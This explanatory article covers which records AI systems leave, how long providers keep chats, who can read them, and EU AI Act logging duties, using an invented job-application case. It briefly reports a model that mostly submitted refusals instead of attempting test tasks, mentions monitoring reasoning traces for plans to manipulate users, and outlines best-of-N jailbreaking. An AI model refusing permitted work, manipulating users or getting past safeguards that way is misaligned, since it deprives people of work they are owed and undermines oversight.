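# Audit logs, source logs and redaction in AI systems: who can inspect what a model did

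## What records does an AI system leave, and who holds them?

An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a computer system and its users did, which an organisation keeps so that someone can check it later. Banks and hospitals kept them long before they used AI. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also leave audit logs, and these have grown as the systems have taken on more work. A chatbot answers questions, whereas an AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can look things up, operate other programs (its tools) and use the results before it finishes. One request to an agent may leave dozens of log entries.

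Log entries come from software that engineers add rather than from the language model itself. This software sits either inside the agent or at a boundary that the agent's messages have to cross, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such logs and describes them as semi-structured. The logging software fixes the format of the times, identifiers and links between steps, while the questions, retrieved passages and model messages are free text. Somebody therefore decides in advance what a log contains, usually without knowing which outcome people will later dispute.

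### One job application, four holders

An invented case makes the records concrete. An employer advertises a post and uses recruitment software to sort the applications. The employer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A software vendor sells the recruitment agent. The agent runs on a language model that belongs to another company, the model provider, and the vendor's software reaches that model over the internet. A fourth company operates a scoring tool that rates candidates from 0 to 100. ("Provider" covers any company that develops an AI system or offers it under its name, so the vendor is a provider too, of the recruitment system.)

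At 09:14 the vendor's software sends the model an application, along with system instructions that set out how the model should behave. The model returns a request for two documents, the job description and the employer's hiring criteria, and the software fetches both from the employer's files. The software then sends everything again with the documents attached, because the model here keeps no memory between requests. The model returns a tool call, which is an instruction to run the scoring tool on the applicant's qualifications and years of experience. The tool returns a score of 41. The software sends a third request with the score added, and the model returns a two-sentence recommendation to reject the applicant. At 11:32 a manager clicks "approve", and the applicant gets a rejection letter.

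| Holder | Entries it may have | What its entries leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Three requests and three replies, with times, the vendor's account and the model version; the text as well, if the provider keeps it | The manager's approval and the letter |
| Software vendor | The whole run, from system instructions to recommendation, and the manager's click | How the model and the scoring tool arrived at their outputs |
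| Employer | Two file reads in its document store, the recommendation, the approval, the letter | Possibly the system instructions and the exact model version |
| Tool operator | One request with the values the agent sent, the score, the version of the scoring formula | The full application, the recommendation and the decision |

The vendor holds more of the records than anyone else, but the applicant has never dealt with the vendor and may not know its name. The holders also keep their records for different lengths of time. If the employer had built the agent itself, two of the rows would merge.

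Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a similar invented case, in which a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which model version was live, which instructions and settings were active, and who approved the release. In many organisations, they write, that information is scattered across configuration files, engineers' tracking tools and email threads. They propose a common set of fields with stable identifiers, so that entries from separate organisations can be matched. The job application records would need these too. Unless the vendor sends a run number with the tool call, the tool operator can see that a score of 41 was recorded at 09:14 but can't connect it to a rejected applicant.

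### Event records and transcripts

The word "log" covers both records that show only that something happened and records that preserve what people and machines wrote. What a reviewer can do with a log depends on which kind it is.

The audit records that Microsoft describes for Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, are mostly event records. Each entry identifies the user, the time, the application, the agent and its version, and the model. It also lists the files that Copilot opened to produce its response, with the name, location and sensitivity label of each. It gives an identifier for each message and marks it as a prompt or a response, but the text is stored elsewhere. Microsoft directs customers of Security Copilot, its product for security staff, to a separate tool for the prompts and responses. For agents that customers build themselves, Microsoft says only that this tool "attempts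 to retrieve" the chat text, so the record of an event may well remain when its text is no longer available.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, makes the same split. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advise software makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because such text is often sensitive and takes up a lot of storage. Tool arguments, tool results and the list of retrieved documents are also optional. Under these defaults, the log for the job application would contain little more than a series of model calls, the name of a scoring tool and the absence of an error. For live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, the standard recommends keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the log. The store and the log can then have separate access controls, so an employee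 with permission to read the log may not have permission to read the conversation.

A transcript is the full record of one conversation or agent run, including prompts, outputs, tool calls and tool results. It may also include the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, though companies often hide that part. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The transcripts showed that it was mostly using the tool to submit refusals, whereas a list of events alone would have suggested that it was working hard on the tasks. In about 30% of its attempts, the model had not engaged with the task at all, and the institute concluded that it could not say whether the model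 was able to solve tasks it had never tried.

Reading at that level of detail takes a lot of work, since many of the transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. The institute's staff used a program to count messages and tool calls across the whole set. They read only a sample by hand, and ran keyword searches and a second language model over only a subset. An auditor reviewing a year of job applications would have to work in much the same way.

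Here, "source log" means the original, unredacted record from which an organisation makes redacted copies, with parts removed or masked. Some people use the phrase for the list of sources a chatbot consulted, but that list is a retrieval record. In the example, the source log is the vendor's complete file on the run, including the applicant's name and address. The retrieval record is two lines of that file, one for the job description and one for the hiring criteria.

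### What each field lets a reviewer establish

| Field | In the example | What a reviewer can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14 for the run, 11:32 for the approval | The order of the steps and the gaps between them |
| User | The vendor's service account; the manager's login | Under whose authority each step ran |
| Model version | The exact release that answered | Whether it is the release that the employer tested |
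| System instructions | "Compare the applicant with the hiring criteria" | What the vendor or employer told the agent to do |
| Input | The text of the application | Whether the agent had the right application, and all of it |
| Retrieval record | Job description; hiring criteria | Which documents the software fetched for the model |
| Tool call | The values sent; the score of 41 | Whether the agent gave the tool correct facts |
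| Output | "Recommend rejection", with two sentences of grounds | What the manager had to go on |
| Human approval | Manager's name, time, "approved" | That a particular person accepted the recommendation |

Suppose the applicant wrote "twelve years of experience" but the tool call contains the number 2. A reviewer who can see both fields can tell that the agent misread the application and that the scoring tool calculated the score correctly from the wrong number. If the reviewer has only event records, they can tell that the tool ran, but not whether a low score came from a misreading or a harsh scoring formula.

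A log that records only the requested model's name does not show which version handled the application, because a general name can refer to different releases at different times. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the standard's list of fields, has separate entries for the model the software requested and the model that answered. Its examples are "gpt-4" for the request and "gpt-4-0613" for the answer.

Retrieval records have a similar weakness. A retrieval record in the OpenTelemetry format should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but it need not include the document's text. If the personnel department rewrites the hiring criteria in June, the identifier from a run in May may lead to the new wording. A version number or a stored copy solves this. Either would show that the document was available to the model, but not that it influenced the output.

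Wang and colleagues list permission information separately from identity, because an agent's name does not establish what it was allowed to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the permissions in force at the time of the tool call, along with the instruction behind the call and its approval status. Permissions change, so a reviewer who looks them up months later may find that the agent has gained or lost rights since the call.

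An employer will probably rely most on the approval entry, because it records a person's part in the decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security standards, which asks for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. These items establish that the manager clicked, but not that the manager read the application, or why the manager agreed. Ojewale and colleagues want the entry to include the approver's reasons and any conditions too. Patterns across many entries, such as forty approvals in four minutes, would also provide evidence about the quality of the review that no single approval could.

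Organisations lose the reasons for a decision more easily than the rest of the record. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that they usually keep the material that went into a decision and the outcome, but less often keep a record of how somebody applied a particular rule to that material. Brandes looked at 25 statements in a public EU database from online platforms that had restricted content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the platform's rule. The sample is small, a language model did the coding (Brandes checked it), and removing a post differs from deciding on a job application, but a record containing only "approved" has the same gap. Timing also matters, because if the manager writes down a reason in August, after a complaint, a reader cannot tell whether it is the original reason or a justification thought of later. For this reason,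 American courts judge government agencies' decisions on the grounds the agencies gave at the time.

As Ojewale and colleagues point out, even a log with every field filled in shows the order of events without proving that one caused another. The score of 41 came before the recommendation to reject, but the model might have recommended rejection even with a score of 75. Entries may also be false or missing.

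### Why running the model again may not reproduce the output

A reviewer who reruns the model to check what it did will often get a different answer, even when the source log contains the instructions, the input and the documents.

A language model's output varies partly by design. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. Output is often not repeatable even at temperature 0, where it should be because the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial model services can give varying answers at this setting.

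The largest remaining cause of different outputs from the same request is other users' traffic. To save time, a server bundles requests from several users into one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds long lists of numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order changes the total very slightly. (In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives a different last digit depending on which pair is added first.) When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a difference of that size can change which one is chosen, and all the text that follows builds on that token. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random draw, does not prevent this. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as "more likely" to return the same result.

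Engineers can prevent batch size from affecting a model's output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations to do this, and how LMSYS built on that work in SGLang, its software for running models. Repeatability is therefore partly up to whoever runs the model, but they have to choose it before the decision is made. If they switch to the repeatable mode afterwards, the reviewer will get a consistent answer, but it may not be the one the applicant got.

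Changes to the system cause more trouble for a re-run than arithmetic does. By September, the model provider may have replaced or withdrawn the version that answered in May, the employer may have edited the hiring criteria, and the tool operator may have adjusted its formula. A re-run would then test a different system.

Re-running is still useful if the old version and documents survive. A reviewer could submit the same application a hundred times. If the agent recommends rejection in 97 runs, the original result was typical of the system; if it does so in 55, chance had a large part in what happened to the applicant. The reviewer could also change one fact, such as a gap in employment, and see whether the share of rejections changes. These tests measure what the system tends to do, so they can't replace a missing transcript as evidence of what it did at 09:14.

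### Reviewability

All of these records concern a single run, and the cause of a bad decision may lie well before it. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) proposed that the whole process around an automated decision, including its human parts, should leave records that let others examine it. They called this reviewability and took the idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Judges in that field mostly examine whether an official reached a decision properly, for example by considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the result was right.

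The paper divides the process into four stages. Applied to the job application, commissioning covers why the employer bought the software, what it asked for and whether it assessed the risks. Model building covers the data and tests behind the language model and the scoring formula. Decision-making covers the run, the manager's part in it and what followed. Investigation covers later audits and any disclosure of the records to outsiders. Nearly everything in the tables above belongs to decision-making. The records from the other stages are in contracts, test reports and minutes of meetings, which logging software doesn't collect.

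Researchers have developed many techniques that try to explain why a model produced a given output, such as estimating how much each part of the input contributed. Cobbe and colleagues accept that these help engineers, but argue that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose somebody chose for it or the assumptions behind its use. If the employer's hiring criteria require an unbroken work history, a perfect explanation would show that the model applied that criterion correctly. A reviewer would need to question whoever wrote the criterion. The useful records are the criteria document, its author and its approval date, which a reviewer can examine without understanding the model's internal calculations.

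*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Transparency is the availability of information about a system. Explainability makes its workings understandable to humans. Auditability, which here includes reviewability, is the capacity of a system to undergo independent, systematic assessment against set standards. On these definitions, an opaque model can still be part of an auditable system if the documents and logs around it are good enough. But the paper also counts opacity as a serious obstacle to audits, so the concepts are harder to separate in practice.

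Cobbe and colleagues argue that records should capture what actually happens, since daily practice drifts from written procedure. The employer's handbook may require managers to read every application in full, but a reviewer can check this only with a record of whether the manager opened the file. They also warn that recording everything threatens privacy and can overwhelm reviewers, so they would fit the records to the people likely to need them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) outlines how records of agents could be divided this way. Developers would get detailed records of runs and errors. Auditors would get the model and policy versions, the agent's access rights and any human overrides. A person affected by an action would see only that action, its claimed basis, the provider responsible and the available remedy.

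Under that scheme, the rejected applicant would receive perhaps half a page, which someone would have to assemble from the files of four companies. To avoid this, Brandes proposes that whoever makes a decision should also make a single record of it at that moment, stating the rule, the evidence, the limits of the decision and how to challenge it. In the example, the manager would have to make this record at 11:32, but the manager's software currently provides only a button.

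## How long do AI companies keep logs, and who can read them?

An applicant who gets a rejection letter in May may not complain until September. By then, some of the four companies in the example will have deleted their records. Each company decides how long to keep its records, within any legal limits. The model provider will probably delete its copy first, because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, normally delete requests from other companies' software after about 30 days. They can keep conversations with their consumer chatbots for years.

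Almost all public information about how long AI companies keep logs and who can read them comes from the companies' own terms and product documents. These contain promises rather than independent findings, and the companies revise them often.

### Consumer and temporary chats

When a user deletes a saved ChatGPT chat, it disappears from the account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, and a court has already ordered it to suspend such deletions. Deletion doesn't affect chats that OpenAI has already de-identified (removed the details that link them to a person) and separated from the account. Uploaded documents that the user saved to the ChatGPT library stay there after the chat is deleted.

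Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* makes the same 30-day promise, with longer exceptions. If the user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models Anthropic has already trained. If an automated system flags a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore still have a score that marks a chat as harmful after deleting the text needed to check it.

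Google keeps chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and users can delete them sooner. But once a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it, along with related data such as language, device type and location. Microsoft also keeps chats with the consumer version of Copilot for 18 months by default.

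| Company and date of terms | Saved chats | Temporary chats | What may survive deletion by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (undated) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | De-identified chats; separately saved files; chats kept for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic (undated) | Until the user deletes them | Not used for training; 30 days on business accounts | Flagged chats, up to 2 years; feedback, 5 years; effects on models already trained |
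| Google (15 July 2026) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours | Reviewed chats, up to 3 years |
| Microsoft (undated) | 18 months by default | No separate period given | No separate period given |

Someone who leaves an unsaved temporary chat in ChatGPT can't reopen it from their history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice, OpenAI might still be able to look it up during that time, while the user would have only what they had copied. Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours when users have turned off saved activity. If they submit feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats and may keep them for up to three years.

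### Business accounts

On a business account, the employer usually decides how long chats are kept, and deleting a chat may only hide it from the employee. Microsoft copies the prompts and responses from its office Copilot into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. Neither the employee nor an ordinary administrator can open this folder directly, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which are used to find company records for legal cases and investigations.

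Suppose an employer's policy is to keep chats for 30 days, and an employee deletes a prompt after ten days. Microsoft's system moves the message to a second hidden folder, where compliance staff can still find it. After day 30, a clean-up program that typically takes one to seven days to run deletes it permanently. Even a policy of deleting everything after one day can take 16 days to take full effect. If the employer places a legal hold on the mailbox, such as for a lawsuit, permanent deletion stops until the hold ends. Microsoft warns customers not to rely on the messages visible in an app to judge what the system has retained.

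An employer can also set Microsoft's software to capture text that employees exchange with ChatGPT, Gemini or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and can apply the same policies to it. If an employee uses a temporary chat in ChatGPT at work, the employer may therefore keep a copy longer than OpenAI does.

Google's business terms of 6 October 2026 set different retention periods for different products. Administrators can keep conversations with the Gemini assistant in Docs and Gmail from 90 days to indefinitely. In the separate Gemini app, they can choose 3, 18 or 36 months, or turn the history off, which reduces the period to 72 hours. Gemini Notebook, a tool for asking questions about a set of documents, keeps uploaded files after the session ends, but not prompts or responses.

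OpenAI's terms have also given employers more control. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an update on 28 May 2026 that lets administrators view, export and delete users' conversations and set the retention period. Previously, according to its summary, only users could view their own conversations. The change probably affected smaller customers most, since OpenAI had already given Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers control of retention in its January terms. According to Slack's listing for the ChatGPT app, the shortest retention period a workspace can set is 90 days.

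### Programming interfaces and zero retention

The recruitment vendor's software reaches the model through an application programming interface, or API. OpenAI may keep two sets of records about API requests. Its abuse monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and the results from classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmful". OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Some API functions also store "application state", the data they need to continue a task. The Responses function stores it for at least 30 days by default, the Conversations function stores it until the customer deletes it, and the embeddings function, which turns text into numbers for searches, stores none. Whether OpenAI still has the May application in September may therefore depend on which function the vendor's engineers chose, for reasons unrelated to record-keeping.

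Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a simpler rule for API customers. Anthropic deletes their data within 30 days, with exceptions for flagged content, legal duties and storage services that the customer controls.

Some customers arrange zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep the text of prompts and responses after processing a request. At OpenAI, the arrangement has exceptions. If the company's scanner detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. Encrypted data that speeds up repeated requests can stay on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours. Functions that depend on storage, including Conversations and file uploads, may still store text, and outside tools are subject to their operators' terms. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention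 from a customer for particular models after written notice.

Anthropic withdrew it more broadly on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days when customers use its most capable models. It argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A classifier that examines each request alone is unlikely to detect the series. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six such models by 9 November, and the rule applies even when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

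OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a different approach to the same problem, called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the text behind it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Within two weeks, Anthropic announced a similar scheme.

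Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends alerts directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026 and has let eligible customers use zero retention in the meantime.

Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want these arrangements, because they owe confidentiality to their own clients and patients. But the arrangements leave somebody in a dispute with the customer worse off, because the vendor could control the only readable copy of its requests. Under ordinary API terms, a second company also has a copy for a month, and an investigator who acts quickly could compare it with the vendor's file.

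Who has the records also depends on who hosts the model. When a customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Foundry service, Microsoft processes the requests and OpenAI has no access to them, so an applicant could not get the records from OpenAI.

### Models on the user's own machine

Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run the model without sending prompts to the developer. DeepSeek also operates its own chatbot, and people who use it do send their text to the company.

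When a model runs on the user's own machine, the developer has no chats to delete, review or hand over. The program that runs the model may save a history on the disk and may send data elsewhere, so the user has reason to check its settings. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers decides whether to log anything. The employer can also alter or delete the logs, and no provider has a second copy.

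### Who can read the chats

Users can read their saved chats until they delete them, but the chat history normally doesn't show classifier scores or who else has opened the conversation. None of the four companies' consumer terms appears to offer users a list of employees who have read their chats.

Classifiers typically check each request as it arrives, so they process more than any person reads. Contracts that exclude human readers still allow these automated checks. Microsoft states that its automated review on Foundry doesn't store prompts or responses. But if the system finds signs of abuse, it may place a sample in a separate store for human reviewers.

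Microsoft says the human reviewers are its own employees, who look up individual requests by number and need a team manager to approve their access at the time. For models hosted in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there. Customers approved to turn off this storage can confirm that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false", but they still rely on Microsoft to follow it.

Anthropic makes the clearest promise about logging its own staff's access to conversations. By default no employee can read retained conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled route, for example after a classifier has flagged it. Anthropic records every access in what it calls a tamper-proof log, which reviewers can't suppress or modify. These commitments appear in terms for organisations that previously had zero retention, and those terms don't extend them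 to consumers. Anthropic keeps the log itself, but eligible organisations can add "access transparency audit logs", which presumably let them see the entries about their data.

Consumers get less protection from human readers. Microsoft has people review some consumer Copilot conversations, and users cannot opt out. Google lets users keep future chats away from reviewers who work on improving its products, but not from those who work on safety.

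Some of the people who read chat logs work outside the company that keeps them. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to trained reviewers at outside firms. This removes the account name but leaves any name or illness the user typed into the chat. Microsoft allows outside research organisations to examine Copilot conversation logs, for example to study how people look for extremist content. Neither company explains in these terms whether it logs what the outsiders open.

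### What administrators get from audit-log products

Microsoft stores chat text separately from its event logs. An employer that builds agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can therefore set the retention period for chat text to zero days and still have a log of who used each agent and when.

Event logs can also contain judgements without the text that was judged. Microsoft's Copilot entries include markers for attempted jailbreaks and for hidden instructions in documents that Copilot opened. An employee accused of a jailbreak would need the prompt to contest the marker. For AI products from other companies, Microsoft keeps event logs for 180 days and charges by the number of entries.

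OpenAI's Compliance API gives owners of ChatGPT Enterprise accounts the conversations as well, with times, uploaded files and the "memories" that ChatGPT has saved about a user. According to OpenAI, some files that users haven't saved to the library can expire after 48 hours, so an administrator may be able to read a conversation about an applicant's CV but not open the CV itself. Google offers logs of users' activity with Gemini through its reporting and investigation tools. It says only the user can see their Gemini conversations in Docs and Gmail, even when they share the file with colleagues.

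Administrators can also read employees' chats, and an employee might reasonably want to know who searched theirs. Microsoft's audit system records eDiscovery searches, but the employer controls that log, so the employee would normally have to ask for it.

### Why providers hide reasoning traces

Even a customer with every prompt and output usually lacks the full reasoning trace, because the provider often shows only a summary of it.

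OpenAI explained its decision to hide o1's reasoning traces from users when it introduced the model, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It hoped to monitor the traces for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user, and argued that this would work only if the model could write freely. It therefore did not want to train the model to make its reasoning polite or presentable, but it did not want to show users the unfiltered traces either. Another reason was competitive advantage, since a rival could train its own model on detailed traces and copy some of o1's abilities cheaply.

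The provider can have the full text of a model's reasoning. Google lists "model thinking steps" among the information it collects from Gemini users. OpenAI and Anthropic can also return encrypted reasoning to a customer's software for the model to use in the next request. The customer then stores a record that only the provider can read, which is the reverse of the arrangement in Private Safety Processing.

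In the recruitment example, the full trace might show that the model took the number 2 from a different line of the application. A summary might include only the fact that the model compared the applicant's experience with the criteria, which would be accurate but useless to a reviewer. Still, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what determined its answer, so losing the trace probably does less harm than losing the tool call. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model on their own machine can read the whole trace.

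### Readers by product type

| Product | User | Customer's administrator | Provider's staff | Automated classifiers | Contractors and outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Own chats until deletion | No access, unless an employer captures the text | Some chats; no public promise of an access log | Yes | Outside reviewers at Google; research organisations at Microsoft |
| Temporary chat | Until the user leaves it | No access, unless an employer captures the text | Possible for safety purposes while the copy lasts | Yes | Possible at Google for safety purposes |
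| Business account | Own chats, within the employer's settings | Full text at Microsoft and OpenAI, with the right tools; activity logs at Google | At Google, only with permission | Yes | At Google, only with permission |
| API with standard retention | What the customer's software displays | The customer's own logs | Flagged text; manager's approval at Microsoft; access log at Anthropic for some customers of its top models | Yes | Reviewers on Microsoft's Foundry are employees |
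| API with zero retention | What the customer's software displays | The customer's own logs | No text; OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images | Yes | No text |
| Model on the user's own machine | Everything the software saves, including the reasoning trace | Whoever runs the machine | No access | Only if the operator installs them | No access |

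## What do laws require to be recorded, kept and shown?

A company must keep logs for longer than its own policy specifies if a law requires it. The most detailed law on AI logs is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its logging rules cover systems it classes as "high-risk", including software that sorts job applications. Providers must build logging into these systems. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and public authorities can ask to see them.

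None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, signed on 8 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and border control. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

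### Which systems the duties leave out

Most everyday uses of AI appear in neither annex, so these rules don't require anyone to log a chatbot's advice about recipes or holidays. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains further exclusions for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and for systems built solely for scientific research. The Act also places no duties on people who use AI privately. Separate vehicle and aviation laws mostly govern AI in cars and aircraft. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a high-risk system.

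A system in an Annex III area can also avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a preparatory task for a human assessment. The recruitment vendor probably could not use this exception by arguing that its agent only prepares the manager's decision. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, and EU data-protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling. A vendor that relied on the exception would still have to write down its reasoning before selling the system, register the system and give the reasoning to the authorities on request. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines on these classifications for the firms that Latvia's central bank supervises.

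The rules leave a bigger gap for older systems. If the vendor puts its agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to the agent's design. A recital (an explanatory note at the start of the Act) equates this with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A vendor that replaces the underlying language model every few months might therefore stay outside the rules if it had planned for those replacements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

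An employer can also take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to filter job applications could therefore have to supply the logging itself.

### What a high-risk system has to log

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must be detailed enough to identify risks and substantial modifications, to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. The article does not list helping a rejected applicant contest a decision as a purpose, though the same logs might help with that.

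The Act prescribes particular entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record at least:

- when each use began and ended
- the reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The third item leaves out searches that found nothing. A police force could search for a thousand faces, find four matches and meet this minimum by keeping input data for only those four. The other items would still record all thousand searches, but a researcher would need the discarded images to find out how often the system missed someone.

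There is no such list for recruitment systems. Whether the law requires only an event record or something closer to a transcript depends on what is needed to monitor the system. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen gives the example of a system that begins to reject applicants from one geographic area. A log containing only times and model calls would not reveal this pattern. To find it, the provider would need each recommendation along with the applicant's location, or at least an identifier that leads to the application. A vendor that omitted these entries would struggle to explain how anyone could monitor its system, though the example doesn't prove that Article 12 requires them.

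Other governments' rules can be more specific about changes to a system. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires government agencies to make their systems auditable from end to end. Its suggestions include logging a system's version, who modified the system, why, and under what authority, but agencies can choose whether to record inputs and outputs.

### The technical standard on AI logging

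A technical standard could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, have been developing one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It describes common logging capabilities and a shared model for the information in a log. In 2025 it became a draft international standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment.

Publication by ISO and IEC would change a vendor's position under EU law only if the European standards organisations also adopted the text and the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A vendor that followed the listed standard would then be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a listed standard, each vendor has to justify its own choice of log entries, and two vendors could reasonably choose differently.

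### Who has to keep the logs, and what "control" means

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* uses almost the same wording for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

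Both duties cover only logs "under their control", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The duty clearly falls on the employer if it runs the recruitment software on its own servers and the vendor can't reach them, and on the vendor if it runs everything and shows the employer only a recommendation. Many online services fall between these cases, because the employer can view the log on a web page but can't stop the vendor from deleting it.

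VDE, a German association for electrical and information technology, paraphrases the deployer's duty as covering logs that are "subject to user access". On that reading, an employer that can view the vendor's log would have to make sure a copy survives, perhaps by downloading it every month. On a narrower reading, the duty would apply only if the employer could keep or delete the entries, so an employer that can only view them would not have to keep them. The employer and vendor can avoid the dispute by stating in their contract who must keep the logs. Article 13 helps by requiring the vendor's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

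These duties apply less directly to the vendor's suppliers. The model provider supplies a component of the recruitment system but isn't the provider of that system, so Article 19 doesn't require it to keep the three requests from 09:14, and it can continue to delete them after about 30 days. Article 25 requires the vendor to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs to comply. A careful vendor would use the agreement to get the exact model version and the scoring formula version with every reply, and would store both itself. The tool operator could have logging duties of its own if its tool is a trained model that evaluates candidates, because that could be a high-risk system under the Act. A fixed formula is probably not an AI system under the Act.

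### The exception for data-protection law

The six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, particularly data-protection law. Logs of job applications contain personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from keeping it longer than necessary. One could read the exception as permission to delete a log after a month for privacy reasons.

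That reading is probably wrong in ordinary cases. The GDPR's general principle sets no number of days, and datenschutz notizen argues that the AI Act's minimum helps an organisation to show why it needs the data for six months. A more specific rule can require earlier deletion. For example, under the AI Act, police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to find a suspect may, in some cases, request authorisation up to 48 hours later, but they must delete the personal data linked to that use if the judge or other authority refuses. After six months, an organisation needs another reason to keep personal data, such as a pending claim.

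Article 18 of the Act sets a far longer period for documents about the system itself. The vendor must keep its technical documentation and quality-management records available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in 2035 might therefore still be able to read how the vendor designed and tested the agent in 2028, long after the vendor had deleted every record of what the agent did to a particular applicant.

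### Which authorities can see the logs

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check that products and AI systems comply with the law. *Article 21* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) is the main rule on access, and it requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs under the provider's control when the authority makes a reasoned request. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU who can also give access. Article 21 doesn't mention deployers, but Article 26 requires them to cooperate with the authorities, whose general market surveillance powers also cover them. Officials must keep what they receive confidential.

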